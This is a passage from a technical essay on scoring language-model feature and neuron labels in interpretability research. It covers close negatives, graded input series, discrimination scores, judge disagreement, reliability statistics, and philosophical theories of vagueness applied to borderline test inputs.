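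These test sets produced the precision of 0.64 and the recall of 0.50, and the average F1 score was 0.56. The labels did carry some information about their neurons, since the F1 score fell to zero when the researchers paired labels with randomly chosen neurons. But the simulation score did not show which labels were better, as its correlation with F1 was −0.1. This may be partly because all 300 labels had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little variation to correlate with F1.

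Some of the errors were systematic. A neuron labelled "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and the days it missed did not follow "on". Another neuron was labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". The researchers wrote pairs of sentences that differed mainly in one adjective, such as "a negligible impact" and "a drastic impact", and found that the neuron responded about as strongly to large changes as to small ones. They also inspected 100 labels whose neurons fired on inputs outside the label, and found at least six where those inputs included opposites of the labelled concept. Most of the errors, however, involved inputs that were unrelated to the label but formed a coherent concept of their own.

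These results come from test sets without ambiguous sentences. Huang and colleagues checked the sentences by hand and judged more than 95 per cent to be valid. Most of the mistakes concerned properties such as spelling, but some arose because the label was vague, and the researchers removed both kinds. Borderline cases therefore can't explain the low precision and recall, which makes these scores stronger evidence against the labels, though they don't show how the labels perform on borderline cases.

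The small number of invalid sentences also does not show that the labels are sharp. GPT-3.5 supplied the words for the precision test, and a language model asked for colour-related words will probably produce clear cases such as "red" and "blue" long before borderline ones such as "rusty" or "pale".

### Close negatives

The sentence about a drastic impact is a hard negative, or close negative. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) search for such sentences by similarity instead of drawing negatives at random. They report that close negatives falsify generated labels more effectively and expose biases in existing methods, whose labels tend to be too broad and to overlook polysemanticity. They also improved the labels by having a model write them in a structured format with separate components and revise them repeatedly.

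EleutherAI suggests making close negatives by replacing the word that activates a feature with a synonym that doesn't, which would show whether the label should name a meaning or a particular word. It also tried texts that activate similar features, but found this harder to interpret because similar features often fire together. OpenAI asked GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples to its own labels and to revise the labels after seeing how the neuron responded to those examples, which raised the scores. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts with several possible labels for each feature and designs experiments to test them. For the feature that fires on "don't stop", the possible labels might be "stop", "'stop' after a negation" and "negated verbs". The inputs "bus stop" and "don't go" separate all three, since "stop" covers only "bus stop", "negated verbs" covers only "don't go",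 and "'stop' after a negation" covers neither.

With a vague label, searching for close negatives also turns up borderline cases. Some inputs are close in wording but clearly don't fit the label, as "drastic impact" doesn't fit "minor impact". But a search for texts that resemble pizza recipes and don't activate a pizza feature will soon reach focaccia and lasagne. If the judge counts lasagne as a related food, the test records an error. A tougher set of negatives can therefore lower the score either because the label is wrong or because it is vague, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

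Before looking at the activations, a tester can sort the close negatives into clear non-cases and borderline cases, though different judges won't always agree on the sorting. If the feature responds to a clear non-case, that counts against the label. Responses to borderline cases are also informative about the feature, but only when the tester considers more than one input at a time.

### A graded series of inputs

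Borderline inputs are most informative in a series that runs from clear cases to clear non-cases. Suppose three features are all labeled "pizza and related food items", and a tester measures their activations on the sentence "For dinner she had …", changing only the food. The activations in this table are invented.

| Food | Status under the label | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
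| margherita pizza | clear case | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| calzone | clear case | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| focaccia | borderline | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| lasagne | borderline | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| minestrone | borderline | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| sushi | clear non-case | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| porridge | clear non-case | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A test that used only pizza, calzone, sushi and porridge would give the label a perfect score for all three features, even though the features behave quite differently on the inputs in the middle of the series.

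Feature A abruptly stops activating after calzone. The narrower label "pizza and calzone" fits it just as well and rules out more inputs, so it is the better hypothesis to test next. Feature B's activation fades gradually, so where it stops depends on the threshold. It is better described as rising with a food's similarity to pizza than by any list of foods.

Feature C is inactive on focaccia but active on lasagne and minestrone, which suggests that it responds to tomatoes. A tester could therefore try gazpacho, a cold Spanish soup made from tomatoes. Gazpacho has little to do with pizza, so a strong response to it would count against the original label, "pizza and related food items", and in favour of "dishes with tomato".

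Someone who sorted the foods by how much tomato they contain would see feature C fade smoothly and feature B jump around. A jump in the middle of a series suggests that the feature may respond to something other than the quality used to sort the inputs, but it is not a reason to reject the label. For a fair comparison, the tester should fix the order before measuring anything and keep the rest of the sentence the same, so that only the food can explain a change.

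Sampling passages by activation strength, as in detection scoring, shows whether a label covers a feature's weak responses as well as its strong ones. But it picks only inputs on which the feature fires, so it would never reveal that feature C doesn't fire on focaccia.

The evidence that graded inputs improve scoring comes from artificial features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tested scoring methods on 80 of them, each with a written rule that set three levels of activation, so the correct label was known. The test was whether a method scored the correct label above one with the levels reversed, using 18 sets of three inputs per feature. DAME, a method that takes the levels into account, beat binary detection by 42 percentage points, with some credit for ties. Its lead over another method, which used activation strength sorted into bins, was only 12 points, so much of its advantage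 over binary detection seems to come from considering strength at all. Real features may not have such tidy levels.

### Labels that many features share

A label can pass tests on close negatives and still fail to distinguish its feature from others. The 722 expert-labelled features that McCann re-examined had only 235 distinct labels, and 82 per cent of the features shared a label with at least one other. The 101 features labelled "plural nouns" came from 18 sites in two language models, and the experts' notes show that they were not interchangeable. For example, some responded to plural nouns in algebra or scientific writing, and others predicted words such as "are" and "were".

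McCann measures the loss of information in bits. Picking out one of 722 features takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits. On average, a label provides 6.65 of those bits, which leaves 2.85, equivalent to a choice among about seven equally likely features.

Detection scoring can't reveal this problem because it looks at one feature at a time. If two features have the same label and fire on the same test passages, they get the same score. McCann therefore proposes a discrimination score, which tests whether a label can tell a feature from its closest neighbours. To calculate it for a feature f, the tester

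1. finds the k features whose firing overlaps most with that of f on a reference corpus;
2. for each neighbour g, collects pairs of texts, t⁺ on which f fires and g doesn't, and t⁻ on which g fires and f doesn't;
3. gives a judge the label of f and asks how likely the feature is to fire on each text;
4. counts how often the judge gives t⁺ the higher probability, and averages the result over the neighbours.

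In symbols, with J(t) for the judge's probability given the label of f,

S(f) = (1/k) Σ_g P( J(t⁺) > J(t⁻) ).

A label that always separates the feature from its neighbours scores 1, and one that is equally true of all of them scores about 0.5. The score can fall below 0.5 if the judge often returns identical probabilities, because the formula counts a tie as a failure. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the judge would compare 32 pairs per feature. McCann proposed the score but did not run it.

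Discrimination scoring would also be useful for vague labels. Suppose one feature fires on Italian dishes and another on the ingredients of pizza, and both have the label "pizza and related food items". The texts that separate them will mention lasagne or yeast, and the judge will have no good reason to prefer either based on the label. The score would be close to 0.5, so the tester would learn that the label is too loose without having to decide whether it covers lasagne.

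McCann also suggests a correction that takes less work, which is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. The score for "plural nouns" would then shrink by a factor of 101. The correction is easy to get around, because rewording the label as "nouns in the plural" for half of the features would double their scores without making the label any more informative.

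The figure of 101 is a poor guide to how often labels repeat in general, because the collection concentrates on grammatical number. Of its 15 most common labels, 13 contain the word "singular" or "plural", and those 13 account for 307 of the 722 features. A random sample of features would cover more varied concepts and might repeat labels less often. McCann expects labels written by language models to repeat at least as often as the experts' labels, but the study did not test this.

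### Scores to compare against

A score of 0.9 means little unless the tester knows what a poor label, or a meaningless feature, would have scored on the same inputs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs they had partly fixed at random values. In the version that came closest to the ordinary SAEs, each feature's direction, the list of numbers it contributes to the reconstruction, had to stay close to a random starting point throughout training. The researchers took 200 features from each SAE, had GPT-4o mini label each one from up to 15 top-activating passages, and tested the label on 50 activating and 50 random passages. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 and the ordinary ones 0.90.

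The labels may still accurately describe when each feature fires, because the restricted SAEs could learn that pattern. When the researchers instead fixed the part that determines which inputs activate a feature, only about 30 per cent of features scored above 0.7. The comparison shows that a high score is weak evidence that an SAE has found concepts the language model uses. It also suggests that testing against 50 random negatives is too easy to reveal much difference between the two kinds of SAE.

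A judge can score well on some tests without reading the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for clues to the answers in how test sets are built. One of the methods examined was fuzzing, a variant of detection in which software marks some tokens in each passage and a judge decides whether they fit the label. In the runs stored on Neuronpedia, the software marks the strongly activating tokens in activating passages and a fixed number of tokens in the others. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the label and the text, counts the marks, and answers "yes" unless the count equals that fixed number. Over 500 features, the rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels. A version that wasn't given the fixed number still beat the language models on 500 new features, by 0.902 to 0.844.

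Simulation scoring has a similar weakness. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five top passages first. Predicting full activation on every token of those passages, and none anywhere else, gives an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, while GPT-4's simulations score 0.160. GPT-4 did not see this order, so it could not have used it. But the result shows how high a score is possible from recognising the top passages without identifying which word in them matters. A broad label such as "food" can get some of that score for a pizza feature, because it distinguishes passages about pizza from random text.

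Chen objects to treating the level of a score as evidence about the label, but did not find that published rankings of features were wrong. The results also don't imply that the judges ignored the labels. When Chen gave both kinds of passage the same pattern of marks, the counting rule fell to chance, while the accuracy of one judge, a Llama model, changed by only 0.001. Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about the label only if it beats every rule that ignores the label, and no longer does so when the tester swaps in a label from another feature. One commercial model, Jev, showed a large difference between real and swapped labels on passages cut at random points, with average correlations of 0.331 and 0.013 respectively.

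Swapping labels at random is a good way to check that the judge reads them, but it reveals little about how broad they are. If the tester replaced "stop" with "plural nouns", the predictions for the "don't stop" feature would become much less accurate, and "stop" would look like an excellent label even though it is too broad. A harder test is to swap in a label that is wrong in the way the tester suspects, such as "food" in place of "pizza and related food items". If "food" scores just as well, the test inputs don't distinguish the two labels, and the tester needs to add inputs about food that has nothing to do with pizza.

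## Finding out which inputs are borderline

To find the borderline inputs, a tester will usually start by asking several judges whether the label applies to each input. If they all accept calzone as a food related to pizza but split over lasagne, then lasagne looks borderline. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes borderline cases as doubtful ones that give rise to competing verdicts, so we would expect judges to split over them. But judges also disagree about inputs that aren't borderline and sometimes agree about borderline ones.

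### Why judges disagree

Judges sometimes give wrong answers because they misread the input or stop paying attention. They may also disagree because they know different things about the input or take the label to mean different things. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* separates tasks that give too little context from tasks that rely on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". It calls the lack of context "ambiguity", a broader use of the word than the one that applies to "bats". Only a poorly defined concept makes an input borderline, so a tester has to rule out the other explanations for a disagreement. The tester can do most of this in four steps.

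1. **Repeat the question.** If a judge who rejected "a slice of Margherita" accepts it the second time, the first answer was probably a slip.
2. **Add context.** Showing the judges a menu should end a split over "He ordered a Diavola".
3. **Fix the reading.** Once all the judges take "related food items" to mean Italian dishes, they should agree about lasagne, though they may still split over spaghetti with meatballs.
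4. **Ask whether both answers would be acceptable.** If most judges think that someone who understood the label could reasonably say either "yes" or "no" to spaghetti with meatballs, the tester can mark it as borderline.

The last question has to come at the end because a judge who doesn't know what a Diavola is might also say that both answers are acceptable.

An answer can change in the first step because the input is borderline, not only because the judge slipped. In a model of vague judgment by the philosopher Paul Égré, people represent magnitudes such as height with some noise and compare them with a personal criterion. Even a careful judge may therefore count someone close to the criterion as tall on one occasion and not on the next. Slips can happen on any input, but this kind of change should cluster in the middle of a graded series. Haldar and Hockenmaier, in *Rating Roulette*,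 found that language models used as judges also gave inconsistent scores from one run to the next, and that in the worst case their ratings were almost arbitrary.

It can be hard to know when to stop adding context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mother who wants to know whether her son is obese. She can use a formula that classes him as obese if the result is above 30, and then a chart of weight for height, but the chart doesn't account for his bones or his ratio of fat to muscle. Nobody can make every possible inquiry, so a tester's list of borderline inputs is always provisional.

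Sometimes judges still split at the fourth step, with each side insisting that the other's answer is wrong. This suggests that they are reading the label in two ways that the tester hasn't noticed, so it is worth going back to the third step. The tester should also ask the judges the fourth question about some inputs on which everyone agreed, because five judges may all say "yes" to focaccia out of habit even though each would accept "no".

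### Forced choice and sets of acceptable answers

Most judge prompts require a single answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this method, called forced choice, with asking judges to mark every answer that could reasonably apply. The paper calls the marked answers a response set. A yes-or-no question has three possible response sets: only "yes", only "no", or both.

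Forced choice hides the judges who would have marked both. Suppose that 40 per cent of judges accept only "yes" for an input, 30 per cent accept only "no" and 30 per cent accept both. If the last group picks at random when forced to choose, the share of "yes" answers is

0.40 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.55.

A group in which 55 per cent accept only "yes" and 45 per cent accept only "no" would produce the same result, although nobody in it regards the input as borderline. Response sets distinguish the two groups. In the first group, 70 per cent mark "yes" and 60 per cent mark "no", which add up to more than 100 per cent because 30 per cent mark both. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how raters choose, forced answers are enough to recover the response sets only if the options make clear which one to choose in every case. One way to do this is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters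 to choose it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

Knowing which inputs are borderline matters when a tester chooses a judge model by comparing its answers with people's. Suppose 20 of 100 inputs are borderline, and people who have to choose say "yes" to all 20. Model A gets every clear input right but answers "no" on the borderline ones. Model B gets 10 clear inputs wrong and answers "yes" on the borderline ones. B agrees with people on 90 inputs and A on only 80, so B looks like the better judge, even though all of A's answers are acceptable and 10 of B's are mistakes.

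Guerdan and colleagues looked for this effect in 11 real rating tasks, covering properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity, with nine commercial language models as judges. They measured how well each judge decided which texts to filter out and how well it estimated the number of texts with a given property. Judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31 per cent worse than those chosen with response sets. In an earlier version of the study, with eight models, Mistral Small was the best judge of toxic comments but came seventh under forced choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first under forced choice, although its filtering decisions were 30 per cent less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were.

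The rankings changed because the models resolved doubtful items differently. The researchers gave each model both kinds of prompt and sampled ten answers per item. They estimated how often a model that chose the negative option, such as "not fluent", would also have accepted the positive one. For the fluency of summaries, this estimate ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models.

The figures of 30 and 31 per cent depend on an assumption about how often people who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. The existing datasets contained only forced answers, so the researchers had to model people's response sets, and they tried a range of values for this rate. When it was below about 0.2 to 0.3, the best forced-choice measure, which compares the proportions of each answer instead of the majority answer, selected judges almost as well as response sets did. So forced choice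 does little harm when few inputs are borderline.

Response sets may take raters more effort, but a tester may not need many. In the experiments, 100 ratings of both kinds were enough to estimate how raters turn response sets into forced answers, and judges selected with this estimate did nearly as well as those selected with complete information. A tester who already has thousands of yes-or-no answers could therefore collect response sets for a small sample. Raters of that sample still need a fixed reading of the label, because a judge may otherwise mark both answers for lasagne only because "related food items" has two meanings.

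### How people describe borderline cases

The wording of the question matters too, because people's answers about borderline cases don't follow simple rules. In *The Psychology of Vagueness*, Alxatib and Pelletier (2011) showed 76 students a picture of a police line-up of five men, ranging in height from 5 feet 4 inches to 6 feet 6 inches. The students marked four statements about each man as "true", "false" or "can't tell". The table shows their answers for the man who was 5 feet 11 inches (180 cm) tall.

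| Statement | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

Nearly half of the students accepted "tall and not tall" as a description of the man, although it looks like a contradiction. About a third of those students had marked both "tall" and "not tall" as false. More than half of the students who accepted "neither tall nor not tall" also accepted "tall and not tall".

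These results make it risky to assume that "no" means the label doesn't apply. While 44.7 per cent of the students rejected "he is tall", only 25 per cent accepted "he is not tall". Alxatib and Pelletier suggest that listeners take a simple statement in its strongest sense, and so don't count a man of middling height as either tall or not tall. Similarly, a judge who says "no" to lasagne may mean only that it isn't a good example of a food related to pizza.

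Offering a third answer doesn't solve the problem. Few students chose "can't tell", perhaps because it sounds like an admission of ignorance. Alxatib and Pelletier also warn that if the third answer suggests a middle value, people may read "true" as "completely true". Only a giant would then count as tall, and even quite tall men would fall in between.

A tester with a graded series can look for each end of the borderline region with a separate question. Alxatib and Pelletier discuss an earlier experiment with 652 Italian students. Some gave the smallest height that makes it true to call a man tall, and others gave the greatest height that makes it false. In one trial the averages were 178 cm and 167 cm, a gap of 11 cm. For the pizza label, one group of judges could pick the last food in the series that is related to pizza, and another group could pick the first that is not. The foods between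 the two answers are candidates for the borderline region. Philosophers dispute whether such a gap shows that the word has no boundary there or that people are unsure where the boundary lies, but a tester can use the gap in either case.

Different judges may also place the borderline region differently. In *Contradictions at the borders*, Ripley (2011) showed 149 students seven pairs of shapes, each a circle and a square, ranging from far apart to touching. Each student rated one sentence for all seven pairs, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The sentence had one of four wordings, such as "The circle both is and isn't near the square" or "The circle neither is nor isn't near the square".

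Average agreement was low at both ends and peaked at 4.1 for the third pair, although more than half of the students gave at least one pair a 6 or a 7. They gave their highest ratings to different pairs, so even the highest average was near the middle of the scale and made people seem lukewarm about the sentences. A tester who averages judges' answers for each input can therefore lose most of the evidence that individual judges regard some inputs as borderline.

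Ripley considers whether the students were using two meanings of "near", one for each half of the sentence. Switching meanings would be easier in a sentence that repeats the word, such as "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square", than in one that uses it once. The highest ratings did not differ significantly between the two kinds of wording, so a switch is unlikely to explain them. Ripley thinks the best explanations are that the students' standard for "near" shifted as they judged, or that the sentences are true of borderline cases. On either explanation, agreement with "it both is and isn't" is a useful sign of a borderline case, though an imperfect one, because 24 students gave the same rating to every pair, and 14 of them chose 1 throughout.

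A tester could ask judges two questions about each input: "Could someone who understands the label correctly say that it applies?" and "Could someone who understands the label correctly say that it doesn't?" Two yeses would mark the input as borderline. This wording doesn't force judges to choose, accept a contradiction or admit ignorance. Neither experiment tried it, so a tester should first check it on a few clear cases. Both questions also need to use the same standard. In Égré's model, asking whether someone is "clearly tall" instead of "tall" shifts the judge's criterion, so "Does the label clearly apply?" would get fewer yeses than "Does the label apply?" even from the same judge.

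### What agreement between judges measures

Researchers often report agreement between judges as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If p_o is the share of inputs on which two judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each gave the same number of yeses and noes as before but at random, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters most for rare concepts. Two judges who each say "no" to a random 90 per cent of inputs will agree on 82 per cent of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but their kappa is 0.

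Suppose two judges apply the pizza label to 50 clear cases and 50 clear non-cases, and agree on all of them. Then p_o is 1 and p_e is 0.5, so kappa is 1. Now add 20 borderline foods on which both judges answer at random, each saying "yes" to 10 and agreeing with the other on 10. On these 20 foods alone, kappa is 0. Over all 120 inputs, p_o is 110/120, or about 0.92, and p_e is still 0.5, so kappa falls only to 0.83, which most researchers would consider high.

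A high kappa on a test set of clear cases doesn't show where the judges would draw the boundary, and kappa can be high on a mixed test set even if they disagree completely about it. It helps to report kappa separately for the inputs that the tester has marked as borderline. Two judges can agree on these because they share a habit, especially if they are copies of the same model, so a high value wouldn't show that the label has a sharp boundary. A low value doesn't show that either judge is bad, because both may regard "yes" and "no" as acceptable and choose differently.

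### How much scores depend on the test

Borderline inputs are only one reason why a label's score may change from one test to another. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* scored labels for SAE features of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one part of the procedure at a time. It measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

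ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within).

A value near 1 means each feature gets about the same score every time. The study treats values below 0.5 as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. The table gives results for Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of activating passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
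| Model that wrote the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Paraphrasing a label made little difference to its simulation or detection score, but drawing new passages from the same corpus changed the scores so much that they were almost useless for comparing features. The ten features with the highest simulation or detection scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance. This instability was not visible in the averages; the mean detection score for Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora.

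Some of the variation between corpora may be real, since a feature for computer code would rarely activate on Wikipedia text. But scores were also inconsistent between two collections of general web text, where this explanation is less convincing. The study used only 100 to 267 features per condition, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Gemini Flash scored every label, so these figures don't include the effect of changing the judge. The study also didn't count borderline inputs, so it can't show how much of the variation they cause. A new draw may change the score because it contains more borderline inputs or because it contains different clear cases. A tester can separate these effects by marking the borderline inputs before scoring, then comparing how much the score varies across several draws with and without them. To compare two labels, the tester should use the same passages and the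 same judge for both.

### Whether a steady answer reveals a boundary

A tester can make a language model's answers more consistent by always taking its most probable reply. If the model then says that lasagne is related to pizza 100 times out of 100, this does not show that the label covers lasagne and that people were just too unsure to say so.

But we would also expect a steady answer if the label left the question open. The Collective Intelligence Project's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* points out that a model asked to choose the better of two equally good options will still favor one, and that its scores shift with how the question is asked. Repeating one prompt 100 times measures the model's preference very precisely but doesn't show what caused it.

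The model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so its answers may summarise how people use "related". This is a good reason to trust it on inputs where nearly everyone agrees, but a weaker one in the middle of a series. The students in Alxatib and Pelletier's study split 46.1% to 44.7% over whether the man of 5 feet 11 inches was tall. A judge that always called him tall would at best match the slightly larger group, and its consistency would make an almost even split look settled.

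To find out whether the boundary comes from the prompt, the tester can change things that shouldn't matter. The tester first records where the judge's answers change from "yes" to "no" in the series of foods from Margherita pizza to porridge. The tester then reverses the order of the answer options, asks whether each food is *unrelated* to pizza, and tries a different model. If the boundary moves from focaccia to minestrone, it depends on the prompt or the model. If it stays in the same place, it may reflect a real pattern in how people use the word, although models trained on similar text could share the same bias. Even a real pattern may reflect only a slight majority, so the tester still has to ask people whether both answers would be acceptable.

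Asking the model that wrote the label whether lasagne counts doesn't settle the question either. Writing the label left this undecided, so if the model now outputs "yes", that is a new choice about what the label covers.

A tester can adopt that choice. "Foods that this model, given this prompt, counts as related to pizza" is an exact label, and a feature that fails to fire on lasagne could refute the claim that it matches the label. But this label replaces the original one, so it needs its own justification, like the cookbook index. The tester would have to publish the prompt, the settings and the exact model version. Once the company that runs the model withdraws it, nobody can find out whether the label covers a food that wasn't in the original test.

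## Scoring by what holds wherever the line is drawn

After marking the borderline inputs, a tester has to decide how they count towards the score, and this can determine whether a label passes. An invented example makes the differences easy to check by hand. A feature has the label "about food", and a tester collects 100 short texts:

- 40 are clear cases, such as a recipe for lasagne. The feature fires on 36 of them.
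- 40 are clear non-cases, such as instructions for a tax form. The feature stays inactive on 36 of them.
- 20 are borderline. The tester ranks these from most to least food-like before measuring any activations. Rank 1 is a review of the service in a restaurant, rank 10 is a news item about wheat prices, and rank 20 is a film review that calls the ending cheesy. The feature fires on ranks 1 to 7 and 11 to 13.

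### Leaving the borderline texts out

The simplest method is to drop the 20 borderline texts. The label is then right about 72 of the remaining 80, or 90 per cent. Huang and colleagues did something similar when they removed ambiguous sentences from their test sets. Dropping such texts makes sense because a label that makes no definite prediction about wheat prices can't be wrong about them.

But this method rewards vagueness. The label's author could excuse each of the eight errors by calling the text borderline. The author might say that a recipe on which the feature didn't fire is mainly about the cook's grandmother, or that a tax form on which it did fire mentions a bakery. The label would then score 72 out of 72, although neither the feature nor the texts had changed. A label so vague that it clearly applied to only one text could score 100 per cent on that text alone.

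The tester therefore has to report coverage, the share of test inputs on which the label makes a definite prediction. Coverage was 80 per cent before the author's excuses and 72 per cent after them. Multiplying the score by coverage gives 72 per cent both times, because the label is right about the same 72 texts.

Coverage shows how many texts a test left out, but not how the feature behaved on them. Out of 100 texts, the label "about food" might be scored on only 80 and be correct for 90 per cent of those, while an exact label is scored on all 100 and is correct for 88. Which label describes the feature better depends partly on the 20 texts that the first score ignores.

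### True on every sharpening

Supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness, offers a way to use those 20 texts without deciding what each one is. In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, Kit Fine (1975) holds that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of making it completely precise, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Fine calls this a principle of non-pedantry, because "truth is secured if it does not turn upon what one means". *Supervaluationism and Its Logics* (Varzi, 2007) describes the lack of precision as immaterial when every way of drawing the line leads to the same answer.

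Fine proposed this as an account of truth and logic, so using it to score experiments is an extrapolation, though a simple one. The tester calculates the score for each admissible sharpening of the label and reports the lowest and the highest. The label passes if the lowest score reaches the pass mark and fails if the highest falls short. Otherwise the result is undecided.

Suppose first that a sharpening can freely count each of the 20 borderline texts as about food or not. There are 2²⁰ ways to do this, just over a million. The most favourable counts a borderline text as about food exactly when the feature fires on it, so the label is right about all 20 and scores 92 per cent. The least favourable does the reverse, and the label scores 72 per cent. With a pass mark of 80 per cent, the test would be undecided.

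Most of those million sharpenings are absurd, however. Some count the cheesy film review as being about food but not the restaurant review. Such sharpenings break what Fine calls penumbral connections. Fine imagines a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. Neither "the blob is pink" nor "the blob is red" is true, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because no acceptable way of sharpening the two words makes them both apply. Penumbral connections also hold between borderline cases of a single word. If Herbert counts as bald, so must a man with fewer hairs, and if a text counts as being about food, so must any text that is more food-like.

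This leaves only 21 sharpenings, one for each place where the tester could draw a line through the ranking. For any line, let F be the number of borderline texts above it on which the feature fires, and S the number above it on which the feature doesn't fire. The score out of 100 is

82 + F − S.

The score is 82 when the line is above rank 1, so that no borderline text counts as being about food. The label is then correct for 72 clear texts and the ten borderline texts on which the feature doesn't fire. Moving the line down past a text adds a point if the feature fires on that text and subtracts one if it doesn't.

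| Last borderline text that counts as being about food | F | S | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 82% |
| rank 3 | 3 | 0 | 85% |
| rank 7 | 7 | 0 | 89% |
| rank 10 | 7 | 3 | 86% |
| rank 13 | 10 | 3 | 89% |
| rank 17 | 10 | 7 | 85% |
| rank 20 | 10 | 10 | 82% |

The range is now 82 to 89 per cent. The label meets a pass mark of 80 per cent wherever the tester draws the line, even though the status of all 20 borderline texts is unsettled. A pass mark of 85 per cent leaves the result undecided, because the label reaches it on 15 of the lines and misses it on the other six. At 90 per cent, the label fails on every line. Dropping the borderline texts gave exactly 90 per cent, which is higher than the score from any ordered boundary.

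The ordered range is also harder to manipulate. Suppose the author again calls the eight errors borderline. The four texts about food would go above rank 1, and the four others below rank 20. This adds eight possible lines, but they all give scores between 82 and 86 per cent, so the range is still 82 to 89. If the sharpenings could ignore the order, calling the same errors borderline would raise the top of the range from 92 to 100 per cent.

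### What a range can hide

Accuracy combines the two halves of the claim, that the feature fires on all texts about food and only on those texts. In the example, the scores for the separate halves vary much more with where the line is drawn than accuracy does. If all 20 borderline texts count as being about food, the label covers 60 texts and the feature fires on 46 of them, a precision of 77 per cent. If none count, the label covers only 36 of the 50 texts on which the feature fires, a recall of 72 per cent. Other lines give precision as high as 91 per cent and recall as high as 92 per cent.

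Oddly, a supervaluationist accepts "precision or recall is at least 85 per cent" without accepting either half. Precision falls below 85 per cent when the line is low in the ranking, and recall falls below it when the line is high, so neither half is true on every line. But at least one half is true on each of the 21 lines.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* records this as a common complaint about the theory, since we normally expect a true "or" statement to have a true part. The same applies if the tester ranks all 100 texts from most to least food-like. "Some text is the last one about food" is then true wherever the line is drawn, though which text is last depends on the line. Supervaluationists reply that there would be a sharp boundary only if "this is the last one" were true of a particular text, and on their theory it is true of none.

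The odd result is useful to a tester because it shows that the label can't be poor on both measures at once, and that which one suffers depends on how broadly people read "about food". The reply about sharp boundaries also matters in practice. The score is highest when the line falls after rank 7 or rank 13, but that is no evidence that the label's boundary is there. A tester who reports only the 89 per cent has used the feature's behaviour to choose the boundary, and then used that boundary to judge the label.

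### Strict and tolerant scores

Another theory starts from a single line and considers how close to it each case falls. Cobreros, Egré and colleagues (2012), in *Tolerant, Classical, Strict*, imagine asking someone called John to divide a group of people into tall and not tall as well as he can. If John may then adjust his answers, he could reasonably call someone just below his line tall, because that person looks about as tall as someone just above it. This suggests two ways for a word to apply:

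- A person is *tolerantly* tall if at least one person who looks about as tall is on the tall side of the line.
- A person is *strictly* tall if everyone who looks about as tall is on the tall side of the line.

Borderline cases are tolerantly but not strictly tall. They are also tolerantly not tall, so Cobreros and colleagues accept that "he is tall and not tall" can be tolerantly true of them. Under supervaluationism the sentence can't be true of them, because it is false on every sharpening.

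In the food example, suppose the tester draws a line after rank 10 and treats texts up to ten ranks apart as similar. All 20 texts are then borderline, because even rank 1 is similar to rank 11, which is below the line, and even rank 20 is similar to rank 10, which is above it.

The claim under test is that the feature fires on a text if and only if the text is about food. For a borderline text, this claim is tolerantly true but not strictly true, whether or not the feature fires. It therefore seems natural to calculate a tolerant score, which counts every borderline text as a success and gives 92 per cent, and a strict score, which counts every one as a failure and gives 72 per cent. Cobreros and colleagues defined tolerant and strict truth, but these scores are an extrapolation from their definitions.

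The definitions also give strict and tolerant versions of each half of the claim:

| Claim | Strict | Tolerant |
|---|---|---|
| The feature fires on all texts about food | 46 of 60 (77%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| The feature fires only on texts about food | 36 of 50 (72%) | 46 of 50 (92%) |

In the top row, the strict version of "the feature fires on all texts about food" covers all 60 texts that are not clear non-cases, because the claim holds strictly only if it holds even for texts that are only tolerantly about food. A tester trying to be strict could easily make the mistake of counting only recipes and other clear cases, which would make this half of the claim easier to satisfy.

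The advantage of the strict score is that an author can't raise it by calling errors borderline. When an author does this, the strict score stays at 72 per cent, while the tolerant score rises to 100. The strict score equals coverage multiplied by the score without borderline texts. But it counts every borderline text against the label. If the tester replaced 20 of the clear texts with borderline ones, the strict score would fall and the tolerant score would rise, whatever the feature did. Either score is therefore worth comparing between labels only if the share of borderline texts is similar.

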